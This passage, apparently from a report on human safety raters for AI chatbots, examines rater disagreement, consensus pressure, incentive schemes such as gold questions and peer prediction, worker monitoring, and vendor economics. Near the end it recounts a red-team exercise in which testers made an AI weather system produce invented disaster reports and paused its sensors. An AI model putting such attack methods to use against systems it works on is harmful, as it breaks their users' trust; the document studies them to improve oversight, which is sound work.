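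The disagreement was smaller than these figures suggest. On a five-point scale, a typical rating was about half a point from the panel's average. But the psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts (0.60 points) than about those that might shame someone for the symptoms of attention-deficit disorder (0.46 points).

The three psychiatrists also disagreed consistently. One criterion was how clearly the response explained a chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses two points out of five, explaining that a high mark required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A vendor that scored the three on agreement might have dropped the strictest, although that psychiatrist was applying a clear standard.

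Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that no better measurement can resolve, but for this criterion that goes further than their evidence. A lab could decide whether its chatbot must give the reminder, then state that decision in the guidelines. The psychiatrists would then give similar scores, though they might still disagree about what a chatbot ought to do.

Other recent work also finds patterns in the disagreement. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, and their education and past experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed about which prompts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and argues that disagreement is "often signal rather than annotator noise." Some disagreement is still error, as with the raters who judged the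 user instead of the chatbot. Automated safety graders also disagree, and some pairs in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had a kappa of only 0.47 or 0.48.

### Learning the client's answer

Ethnographers have watched data workers learn to suppress such differences. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, visited two companies that labeled images for clients and interviewed workers, managers and engineers. They did this fieldwork in 2019, before labs had chatbots to test on this scale, and the labeling tasks were unrelated to safety.

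At the company in Sofia, Bulgaria, workers outlined damage on photographs of cars. The man who briefed them and checked their work did not know what the client wanted the pictures for, and said he didn't ask. When workers labeled the damage inconsistently, he called them into the office to go over it. The founder called these sessions "alignment meetings" and told the researchers that most errors came from different interpretations rather than laziness. She described the remedy as "the standardization of everyone's understanding."

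The other company, in Buenos Aires, once let its workers devise their own categories. They had to count the vehicles at a gas station for a prospective client and soon ran into questions such as whether an SUV is a car. Several worried that they did not know what the client expected. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity," one reviewer said.

*Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study of full-time annotators, found that they rarely questioned how managers and clients influenced their understanding of the data.

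This deference is harmless when the client is entitled to define the answer. An insurer can decide what counts as a scratch, and needs everyone to use the same definition. Likewise, a lab can decide whether its chatbot may swear. But a lab also hires raters to report problems it has not thought of, and a worker who has learned to ask what the client wants is less likely to mention them. Neither study measured accuracy, so they are evidence that workers defer to clients but don't show how many failures go unreported as a result.

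### Three ways to raise agreement

One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that in the company's consensus meetings, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers." Researchers in the same article said that working together can improve accuracy, but Casilli, a sociologist who studies data work, warned that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the decision. The rater's account shows that a vendor can end up with two matching labels even when one of the raters hasn't changed their mind. But it is one anonymous person's testimony, and doesn't show how often raters are bullied or whether the forceful ones were usually wrong.

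*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a large set of safety labels for questions and answers. The researchers, at Peking University, hired about 70 raters through a vendor, AIJet Data. To be hired, a rater had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. After the vendor had reviewed a batch of labels, the researchers checked at least 10% of it. Under the contract, they accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked.

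For the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch, and the vendor urgently asked for meetings. Raters and researchers disagreed, for example, about whether a false answer was also harmful and how a chatbot should discuss gun control. The researchers then split the task in two. Raters first checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, one at a time, and only later ranked the answers. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months, it rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

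Much of this was probably real improvement, because 14 specific questions are easier to answer consistently than a single vague one. But the raters were also learning the researchers' opinions. Under the final guidelines, they were to judge facts only where safety, law or morality was at stake. For example, they were supposed to label as safe a wrong answer about the events of January 6. A rater who had been reporting such errors would have learned to stop. Ji and colleagues recognized this danger and gave it as one reason for not demanding 100% agreement. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from a related project with the same 90% rule, gives the same reason.

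The raters agreed with one another on only 82% of safety labels. Since they labeled about 55% of the answers unsafe, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63. They agreed with the researchers more often, possibly because the researchers saw batches that the vendor had already reviewed.

The 90% rule would also work badly on a safer model. In BeaverTails, a rater who marked every response safe would have matched fewer than half of the labels, but on a chatbot that fails 2% of the time, the same rater would match about 98% of them and meet the standard.

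The third case is AfriGuard, a set of prompts in ten African languages for testing whether models recognize and refuse unsafe requests. For each language, three native speakers labeled about 2,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and assigned each to one of ten categories. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) told the annotators for some languages that their agreement was relatively low and asked them to review their labels carefully, without saying which ones were in dispute.

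After the review, agreement was nearly perfect, with an average kappa of 0.985 for safe and unsafe labels and 0.977 for the categories. In four of the languages, all three annotators agreed on essentially every safe or unsafe label.

Azime and colleagues made it harder for annotators to copy one another by not identifying the disputed prompts. Safe and unsafe prompts may also have been easy to tell apart, because the researchers had asked a language model to write two clearly safe and two clearly unsafe requests for each scenario. It is more surprising that the three Wolof speakers chose the same category every time, since a prompt could belong to several categories and annotators had to choose the most apparent one. They may have settled on the same conventions, or each may have dropped unusual choices after learning that agreement was low, but neither would necessarily make the labels more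 accurate.

### Corrected mistakes and withdrawn reports

A good defense of these methods is that a second look fixes real mistakes. A rater who has been judging the user's words instead of the chatbot's should be told. Clearer rules can also make labels more accurate, as Laux and colleagues found with photographs of building entrances.

But agreement rises just as much when raters withdraw correct reports as when they correct mistakes. In the example with three raters and 200 subtle failures, exactly one rater would flag 232 of the 10,000 answers, correctly in about 86 cases and falsely in 146. If the vendor asked for a review and everyone who had reported alone withdrew the report, the three would agree on all 232 answers, and the lab would lose the 86 real failures. If they instead reread the answers and judged every one correctly, they would also agree on all 232, but the lab would keep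 the 86 failures and discard the false alarms.

To tell these outcomes apart, a vendor has to keep the labels from both before and after the review. It could then count how many changed from "failure" to "no problem" and how many changed the other way. Experts could judge a sample of the changed labels without knowing which version came first. Gold questions, whose answers the vendor already knows, would show whether the detection rate rose or fell.

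An experiment could also separate the effect of rereading from the effect of pressure to agree. The vendor would ask half the raters to check their work again, without mentioning agreement, and tell the other half that their agreement was low. If both groups corrected the same number of mistakes but the second group withdrew more correct reports, the vendor should ask raters for a second reading without telling them their agreement scores.

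## Payment rules designed to draw out careful reports

A second reading helps only if raters have a reason to do it carefully. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules to make careful, honest labels the most profitable. Researchers have tried two of the rules below on paid workers: a bonus for answering gold questions correctly, and a rule called "double or nothing". Only the bonus trial used safety labels. Support for the remaining rules comes from proofs and simulations.

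### Gold questions

A vendor mixes gold questions in with ordinary tasks and doesn't tell raters which ones they are. It can use the results to pay bonuses, retrain raters or drop them.

Ordinary answers make poor gold questions when failures are rare. If experts label 100 answers from a chatbot that fails 2% of the time, they will find only about two failures. The vendor therefore has to plant extra failures. Suppose a careful rater catches 60% of failures and a careless one 30%. With ten planted failures and a pass mark of five, the careful rater fails 17% of the time and the careless rater passes 15% of the time. Bringing both error rates below 5% takes about 30 planted failures, with a pass mark of 14. To get 30 failures from ordinary answers, the vendor would need about 1,500 gold questions, or 75 hours of each rater's time at three minutes an answer.

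*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels. Someone who works 29 hours a week at three minutes an answer produces 580 labels a week, so the rule gives 24 gold questions. If the vendor picked those 24 at random, there would be a 62% chance that they contained no failures.

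False alarms need fewer gold questions, because a specialist can check the reports that raters file.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred. They say the questions should look like ordinary tasks and have unambiguous answers, since a "wrong" answer to an ambiguous question may be a fair difference of opinion. They find such questions by picking the pairs of answers on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then filter the selection.

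They tested the method on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. Each person saw nine prompts from a safety dataset, with two answers to each, and chose the safer one. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the others. For the other half, they contained an instruction to choose a particular answer. The table gives people's accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

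| | Got both gold questions right | Got at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Questions containing an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden questions separated good raters from weaker ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. With only 45 people in each half, that difference could be chance. The experiment suggests that gold questions can identify weaker raters, but it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. The proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues provides better evidence on bonuses because it included a group with no bonus.

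Gold questions with certain answers also tend to be easy. The failures a reward model is most confident about are probably blatant, so a rater could pass the gold questions by skimming for those and still miss a subtler error, such as a wrong dose. And if a rater flags a gold answer for a harm the experts overlooked, the vendor will mark the rater wrong.

Checking raters on ambiguous tasks takes far more work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully attentive rater from one who sometimes guesses. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the estimate was between 100 and 500, even on very favorable assumptions about what the expert knows. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would require an expert to inspect 10% to 50% of them, and the vendor might as well pay experts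 to do the rating.

They propose giving raters some of the same items twice and checking whether they choose the same label both times. In their model, the chance of a match is

½ + η × (1 − δ) ÷ 2

where η is the share of items the rater reads attentively and δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater matches their own labels 95% of the time, while one who guesses on a fifth of the items matches 86% of the time. This method would not penalize a nurse for noticing what others miss, as long as she noticed it both times. But the model assumes that careless raters choose at random. Someone who labels every answer "safe" is perfectly consistent.

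### Pass marks and recognizable questions

A pass mark also lets raters judge how much care they can drop. A rater who is nearly certain to pass can relax until the result is in doubt again, so adding gold questions removes doubt about who deserved the bonus much more slowly than it would if effort never changed. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that with n gold questions, the variance of the result therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 questions to 400 reduces it by a factor of about 2.3.

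Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the company's loss from not directly seeing effort shrinks at the same slow rate under a pass-or-fail bonus. If pay rises steadily with the score, the loss is inversely proportional to the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. A vendor with many gold questions would therefore probably do better to pay for each correct answer than to set a pass mark.

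Raters may also learn to recognize the gold questions if a vendor has only a small pool and repeats them, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* warns. Suppose the raters read only the gold questions carefully, catching 60% of the failures there but 10% elsewhere. With a true failure rate of 2% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, they would report a failure rate of about 0.7%. A lab that trusted the gold scores and applied the Rogan and Gladen correction would conclude that its chatbot fails 0.3% of the time.

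*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of methods, describes "programmatic gold", questions that software generates from tasks with known correct answers. For safety raters, the software might change a dose in an answer that doctors had approved. This would give the vendor a steady supply of new questions, though experts would have to confirm that the altered answers were dangerous.

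### Paying for planted errors

Gold questions drawn from ordinary work become a weaker incentive as models improve. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a worker who reviews labels suggested by an AI system, much as a rater might review an automated grader's verdicts. The suggestion is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e corrects a wrong one with probability q(e). The final label is then correct with probability

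1 − p × (1 − q(e))

When p is small, expected accuracy is close to 1 whether or not the worker tries. The researchers prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct labels and the worker is risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. The necessary payment also rises without limit as p approaches zero under any other rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for a correct label than for an incorrect one. This result covers random spot checks and some forms of scoring by agreement.

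In the earlier example, an extra minute cost the rater 33 cents and raised the chance of noticing a failure from 75% to 95%. At a 2% failure rate, that meant one more correct label in 250, so a vendor paying for correct labels would have to pay about $83 for each one to make the minute worthwhile. If the chatbot failed 0.2% of the time, the vendor would have to pay $833.

Yin and colleagues propose "sentinel" tasks, in which the vendor deliberately shows a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus if the worker corrects it. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, the bonus has to satisfy

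0.05 × (0.95 − 0.75) × bonus ≥ $0.33

or about $33. A careful rater would catch 95% of the sentinels, so the bonuses would average $1.58 a task however rarely the model failed. This is much more than the 33 cents that the extra minute costs the rater, because the vendor also pays for sentinels that a less careful rater would have caught. The vendor could recover some of the difference by lowering the base fee.

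In the model, workers can fail to correct a wrong suggestion but never reject a right one. A real rater could collect every bonus by marking everything as a failure, so the vendor would also have to deduct money for false alarms.

To keep workers from recognizing sentinels, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine AI mistakes that people have since corrected. A lab could collect these from confirmed failure reports. The paper's experiments used real survey and protein data but simulated workers, who responded to the bonuses exactly as assumed in the model. The reported budget savings of about 70% to 80% are therefore not evidence of how paid raters would behave.

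### Double or nothing

Raters sometimes guess because a guess pays better than admitting they don't know. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule that gives unsure workers a financial reason to skip a question instead. In one version, a batch contains three gold questions and the reward starts at 10 cents. Each correct gold answer doubles the reward, up to a maximum of 80 cents. A skip leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

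Suppose the reward has reached M and the worker thinks an answer has probability p of being right. Answering gives an expected reward of

p × 2M + (1 − p) × 0 = 2pM

while skipping keeps M. Answering is better only if 2pM is greater than M, that is, if p is above 50%. The size of M makes no difference, and since the worker doesn't know which questions are gold, the same reasoning applies to all of them. For a different threshold T, a correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T. With a threshold of 75%, for example, it multiplies the reward by 1.33.

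Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that makes workers skip questions when their confidence is below the threshold and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. It is also hard to exploit by guessing. Someone who guesses at random on three two-choice gold questions has a one-in-eight chance of earning 80 cents, and so averages 10 cents. If the vendor instead paid separately for each correct answer, with the same 80-cent maximum, the guesser would average 40 cents.

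The proof assumes that every question has one correct answer, that workers know how confident they are, and that they try to maximize their expected pay. Shah and Zhou extend the proof to workers who dislike risk, which changes the payment amounts.

The researchers tested the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, ranging from labeling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per correct answer and had to answer everything, 35 could skip questions under the new rule, and 35 stated how confident they were under an extended version. Workers under the new rules made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and usually cost no more. In the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers also combined several workers' answers by majority vote. Skipping usually reduced the error rate of the combined answers too, often by half or more.

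Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary, since workers were paid under the new rules only briefly and in small sums. These workers also had a skip button that the others lacked, so some of the improvement may have come from the button. An experiment that offered the button to everyone could separate its effect from that of the payment rules.

The 50% threshold doesn't suit safety labels. A rater choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" can always be at least 50% sure of one of them, so skipping never earns more on average than answering. If the gold questions come from ordinary answers, a rater who marks all three "safe" without reading will earn an average of 75 cents out of 80. If half the gold questions are failures, the same rater will average 10 cents, no more than for skipping everything. The vendor would therefore need both planted failures and a higher threshold.

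The rule also conflicts with the need for many gold questions. A rater who is right 95% of the time has an 86% chance of answering three without an error, but only a 36% chance of answering 20. Few people would accept that risk for their main income, so the rule is better suited to a small bonus on top of a wage. Shah and Zhou used it this way, also paying everyone a small fixed amount.

They suggest sending frequently skipped questions to an expert or to more workers, which Google's rule against skipping unfamiliar subjects makes harder.

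### Peer prediction

Peer prediction methods pay raters according to how their labels compare with other people's, so they need no known answers. The simplest version pays for agreement, but it pays the most to raters who don't read. If two raters each earn $1 whenever their labels match, and both always say "safe", they earn $1 for every answer. The two working raters from the previous section, who each detect 60% of failures, would average 98 cents per answer and have to read 10,000 answers.

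Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, subtract the agreement that two raters would reach without reading. In the simplest version, a rater gets one point for matching a colleague's label on an answer they have both seen. The vendor then takes the rater's label on a second answer and the colleague's label on a third, and deducts a point if those match. Since these are different answers, the labels can match only because of how often each person says "safe" or "unsafe". On average, the score is

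agreement on the same answer − agreement on unrelated answers

which is the top line of Cohen's kappa. If both raters always say "safe", they gain a point and lose it again every time. If only one of them does, the labels match 98.3% of the time on the same answer and 98.3% of the time on unrelated ones, so the average score is still zero.

The table assumes a 2% failure rate and a payment of $1 a point. In the last row, neither rater reads the answers, and both flag any that contain a certain word, which appears in 2% of them.

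| What the two raters do | Plain agreement | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both read and report honestly | 98.1 cents | 1.4 cents |
| One reads, one always says "safe" | 98.3 cents | 0 |
| Both always say "safe" | $1 | 0 |
| Both flag the same word | $1 | 3.9 cents |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can earn more by changing only their own behavior, and that no other equilibrium pays more. But they assume that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the answer, and that raters don't collude. The word-spotters break the first assumption because they can tell the answers apart with almost no effort, and they earn nearly three times as much as the honest raters.

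The rewards are also very small when failures are rare. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the rewards shrink toward zero as one label becomes nearly certain. To pay honest raters an average of $1 an answer in this example, the vendor would have to make each point worth about $72, and a rater's income would depend heavily on a few answers. The paper proves these results mathematically and does not test the rule on workers.

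### A harm that most raters miss

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats minorities much better than plain agreement does. Suppose a rater notices a harm and the colleague has probability g of flagging the same answer. Let f be the share of all answers that the colleague flags. Reporting the harm instead of passing the answer changes the expected agreement by 2g − 1. It also changes the expected deduction, by 2f − 1, because the rater now says "unsafe" slightly more often. The net gain from reporting is

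(2g − 1) − (2f − 1) = 2 × (g − f)

Under plain agreement, a rater gains by reporting only if g is above 50%, whereas under this rule the colleague only has to be more likely to flag this answer than an average one. In the running example, raters flag 1.7% of answers, so a rater gains by reporting a harm that one colleague in ten would also see. A rater who is the only one able to see the harm still loses slightly by reporting it.

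The result is worse on hard prompts. If 30% of answers are failures and raters detect 60% of them, they flag about 18% of all answers. Reporting a harm that only 10% of colleagues would see then lowers the rater's expected pay. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that raters who try are right at least half the time.

A vendor could choose the colleague more carefully. If it compared a nurse's labels on medical answers with another nurse's, g would rise and reporting would pay again. But the vendor would need to know in advance which raters are likely to notice the same harms, and matching them wouldn't help a rater who sees a problem that nobody else on the project can recognize.

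Expert checks can reward even that person, provided the expert recognizes the harm. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study a simple rule that sometimes pays a rater for agreeing with a trusted evaluator and otherwise pays them regardless of their answer. They prove that it gives stronger incentives than a large set of peer prediction methods while using the trusted evaluator less. Dasgupta and Ghosh, however, say random checks waste too much effort at the scale needed. The disagreement is partly about effort, and for safety work, who is right depends on which answers the expert checks. At a 2% failure rate, about 98 of every 100 randomly chosen checks would be on acceptable answers, whereas checking planted failures spends the expert's time on answers where raters' care makes a difference.

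### Watching the worker

A vendor can also try to observe workers' care directly by recording what they do on their computers. On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, Scale AI's platform, with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers on workers and the recording of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research group DiPLab found that the data could be turned into a video replay of a work session. The complaints also object to repeated identity checks using documents and video of workers' faces.

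*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. The company said that it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them and switch on the screen recorder themselves, and that monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' confidentiality and ensures accurate pay. As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

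Outlier's notice from August 2026 describes the screen recorder, which is separate from the web trackers in the complaints. On some projects it captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Workers can refuse the recorder, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects.

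AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including one advertisement that showed an Outlier dashboard. If a lab pays for a doctor's judgment but someone else is using the doctor's account, a bonus for careful reading won't fix the labels. Identity checks can catch this, and screen captures can catch a rater pasting answers into a chatbot, unless the chatbot is on another device.

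Recordings can also give some indication of how carefully raters work. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* cites 2011 research by Rzeszotarski and Kittur, which found that traces of workers' behavior could predict the quality of their output. A recording might show that a rater labeled a 500-word answer after four seconds, too quickly to have read it. A more detailed one might show that someone began writing a failure report, deleted it and chose "no problem", which would be rare direct evidence of a withheld report.

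But a rater can scroll through an answer at a normal speed without taking it in, and a doctor may recognize a wrong dose at a glance. One image a minute gives the vendor about three pictures of a typical task, none of which can show whether the rater understood the answer. If pay depends on the recordings, raters also have a reason to look busy, just as workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model put their effort into whatever the employer measures. Some may avoid looking up a drug in another tab in case the software wrongly flags it as cheating.

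No account of the Outlier dispute reports whether monitoring improved label accuracy. A vendor could test this by randomly assigning raters to projects with or without the recorder, planting known failures in both, and comparing how many each group caught.

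## Vendors and subcontractors between the worker and the lab

The vendor usually runs the gold questions, agreement scores and screen recorders, and it has its own commercial interests. It recruits evaluators, trains them in the lab's guidelines, checks their work and pays them. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's March 2026 report for SOMO, distinguishes two main kinds of vendor. Outsourcing firms such as Appen, Telus Digital and Sama employ or contract people to deliver a service. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker and Scale AI offer tasks to a large pool of independent contractors.

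A lab wants to learn how its model fails, while its vendor wants to deliver a large volume of work at a profit and win the next contract. These interests coincide as long as the lab can recognize poor work, because a vendor that delivered it would lose the client. They diverge when the lab cannot see the faults, as when a rater marks a dangerous answer as safe.

Critics of this arrangement claim that workers don't get the context they need from the lab, that the lab doesn't hear everything workers find, and that vendors competing on price rush their workers. The evidence comes from interviews, surveys and journalism. None of the studies below compared how many failures outsourced and in-house evaluators caught in the same set of answers.

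### The vendor's position

Vendors often depend on a few large clients. Silva found that a single client could account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the big technology companies each use several vendors and can move work among them. Google supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue until it ended the contract in 2024, saying it was improving efficiency and would transfer the work to new suppliers. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and shed at least 100 direct employees. A year before the contract ended, Appen's US raters on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The timing doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the raise, but it is unlikely to encourage other vendors to ask Google for more money or time.

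A lab that wants to reward the better vendor may not be able to tell which vendor is better. Suppose one vendor's raters detect 60% of failures and another's detect 80%, both with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. On the 10,000 answers in the running example, the first vendor reports 169 failures and the second reports 209. Without known answers, the lab can't tell whether the second vendor's raters are more careful or just stricter. If the second vendor also charges more, the lab may well choose the first.

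Changing vendors can also distort a trend. If the lab moves the work to a third vendor whose raters detect only 45% of failures, the measured failure rate falls from 1.7% to 1.4% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Similar drift can occur under a single vendor because few raters stay long enough to prevent it. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median worker had been with their employer for one year.

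### What workers learn about the task

Raters often don't know whose chatbot they are judging, and the guidelines may not specify who will use it. This matters because an answer that is acceptable for an adult can be dangerous for a child.

*Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of why such information goes missing. It draws on interviews with 23 people who write tasks such as labeling hate speech and red-teaming, 16 from industry and seven from universities. Most had posted their tasks on Prolific or Mechanical Turk, so usually only a platform stood between them and the workers. The "risk" in the title is the risk that disturbing material poses to workers' well-being, not the danger that a model poses to the public.

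Designers varied widely in how they warned workers about sensitive content. One designer explicitly warned workers about hate speech and explained why it might upset them. Another thought an honest description of the task was warning enough. Some deliberately kept descriptions vague because they feared that a warning would influence the answers or drive people away. One recommended telling workers that a study was about their opinions of a computer system, without mentioning that it was collecting concerns about sensitive topics.

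Labs have a good reason to withhold context, because raters who know that a lab suspects its chatbot of racism may start to see racism in borderline answers. But one designer had the impression, which was not measured, that workers who had received too little warning wrote more short, vague responses, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention. If that is right, withholding context to avoid bias may make workers label less carefully.

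The study only partly supports the first claim. It shows that workers often lack information about what they are about to see, but the designers sometimes withheld it deliberately, so raters could remain uninformed even if a lab removed every vendor.

According to the Guardian, a GlobalLogic guideline from April 2025 let a model repeat hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence or lies that the user had supplied, though the model still could not produce such content itself. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters, said the model had previously been forbidden to use racial slurs at all.

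Google denied changing its policies on hate speech, but the Guardian pointed out that in December 2024 the company had added exceptions to its public rules on the use of generative AI, for cases such as education and art in which the benefits to the public outweigh the harm. Google's denial may be consistent with the new guideline if Google regards the guideline as a way of applying an existing policy. Unlike the exceptions, however, the guideline depends on who typed the words first rather than on the purpose of the conversation. It allows a chatbot to quote an abusive message to help the victim answer it, but also to repeat the abuse because a user enjoys it, and a rater who sees only the guideline has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

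The change also affects the measured failure rate. Suppose 60 of the 200 failures in the running example are cases where the chatbot repeated what the user wrote. Once raters stop counting them, the rate falls from 1.7% to 1.3%, although the chatbot gives the same answers. Staff who know about the new rule can recalculate the earlier figure, but anyone who sees only the two percentages will think the chatbot has improved.

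Raters also have trouble getting answers to questions about the rules. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company expected 97% accuracy, although its documents did not cover the range of responses the worker had to rate. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic had forbidden its content moderators to ask each other too many questions while holding them to the same 97%. An AI fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. The vendor could check that guess by recording which version of the instructions each rater had when they made a mistake.

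### What the lab hears back

A failure report often bypasses some of the companies between the worker and the lab. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a Sama employee, whom it calls Grace, who said that all her work for Meta ran on Meta's own software, which also tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks. Sama added only a program for recording attendance. With this arrangement, the client can receive each label as soon as the worker submits it, however many firms are involved in paying the worker.

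The software doesn't carry anything that has no place on the form, such as a rater's suspicion that the guidelines overlook a whole type of harm. To report that, the worker needs a person who will listen. Some of the designers in Qian and colleagues' study had chosen not to ask for workers' comments. One stopped collecting them, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. Another thought comments on one product would be of no use for the next. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so anyone who found the material unbearable and left early never saw it. A designer got around a similar problem by adapting a survey tool to open a feedback box whenever someone tried to quit.

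Disputes between workers and reviewers can also go unreported to the lab. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their response. Managers found appeals laborious and advised workers to raise their average by completing more good tasks instead. If the response had correctly reported a failure, the worker could have recovered their score this way without the lab ever learning of the failure.

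Red-teamers' findings are harder to record on a form, and can embarrass people. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Only two worked for outside firms that companies hired to test their systems. Both described pressure to go easy on the "blue team", the people defending the system.

One of the two outsourced red-teamers had tested an AI weather forecasting system. His team first made it produce invented disaster reports, which managers liked enough to consider using for publicity. Then the team broke into the system's back end and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's design. The red-teamer said that the leaders were furious and ordered the team to halt its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said. The other red-teamer said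 that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, because it would save trouble later. He also described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

These accounts are among the most direct evidence that commercial and organizational pressure can stop people from finding failures. In the weather case, though, the report of the flaw did reach the leaders, but they missed whatever the team would have found next. The red-teamer also doesn't make clear whether the angry leaders worked for the client or for his own firm, so vendors may not be to blame.

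Employees also met resistance. An in-house engineer who tested an app for trying on makeup and clothes said her colleagues joked that the red team and the product director were always on opposite sides. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Serious problems found that late are harder to fix, whoever reports them. Ren and colleagues recommend starting earlier, when the design is easier to change. Two outsourced testers are too few to show whether vendors make the problem worse.

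### From a low bid to a short deadline

Suppose a vendor charges a lab $1 for each label and pays its raters $15 an hour. A rater who takes three minutes per label brings in $20 an hour, which leaves $5 for managers, quality checks and profit. A rival then offers to do the work for 80 cents a label. If the first vendor matches the offer and changes nothing else, it has $1 an hour left. To keep its $5, it must either get 25 labels an hour from each rater, at 2 minutes and 24 seconds per label, or cut the wage to $11.

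Price competition therefore doesn't necessarily lead to time pressure, because vendors can lower wages or cut back on quality checks instead. Time pressure also depends on how the lab pays the vendor. A vendor that bills by the hour earns more when its raters take longer, so the lab may be the one that insists on a short AET.

GlobalLogic's work for Google offers evidence of both effects. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest that GlobalLogic may use seven or more staffing subcontractors so that they bid against one another on labor and other costs, though they don't document the bidding. Fraizer found that workers hired through the agencies earned only about two-thirds as much as their colleagues after the agencies took their share, which is a cut in wages rather than in time.

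A worker at Digitive, one of the subcontractors, recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of rating projects for Google told workers, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job." He said this was because they had not yet won the project. If the account is accurate, the vendor was using the raters' speed on one job to compete for another, and the raters knew their jobs depended on it.

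This is one person's memory of one meeting, but it fits with what vendors tell their investors. According to Silva, Telus has listed the loss of major contracts and "client consolidation" as business risks, and acknowledged that clients may push for lower prices. The claim that lower prices make raters work faster is therefore plausible and has some direct support, but no one has shown how many failures raters miss as a result. A lab could break this link by setting a minimum time per task and a minimum wage in its request for bids, so that vendors had to compete on something else.

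### Sama

The best-documented contract between a lab and a vendor is an early one between OpenAI and Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, many of which described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in detail. Sama's workers labeled the passages so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognize such material and keep it out of ChatGPT. Their job was close to a rater's, although they were producing training data for a safety tool rather than testing a model.

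*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, TIME, 2023) reports that OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and said that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and the analysts who checked the labels. These are real costs, so the difference between price and wage was not all profit. But the figures show that a lab can't infer what its raters earn from what it pays the vendor.

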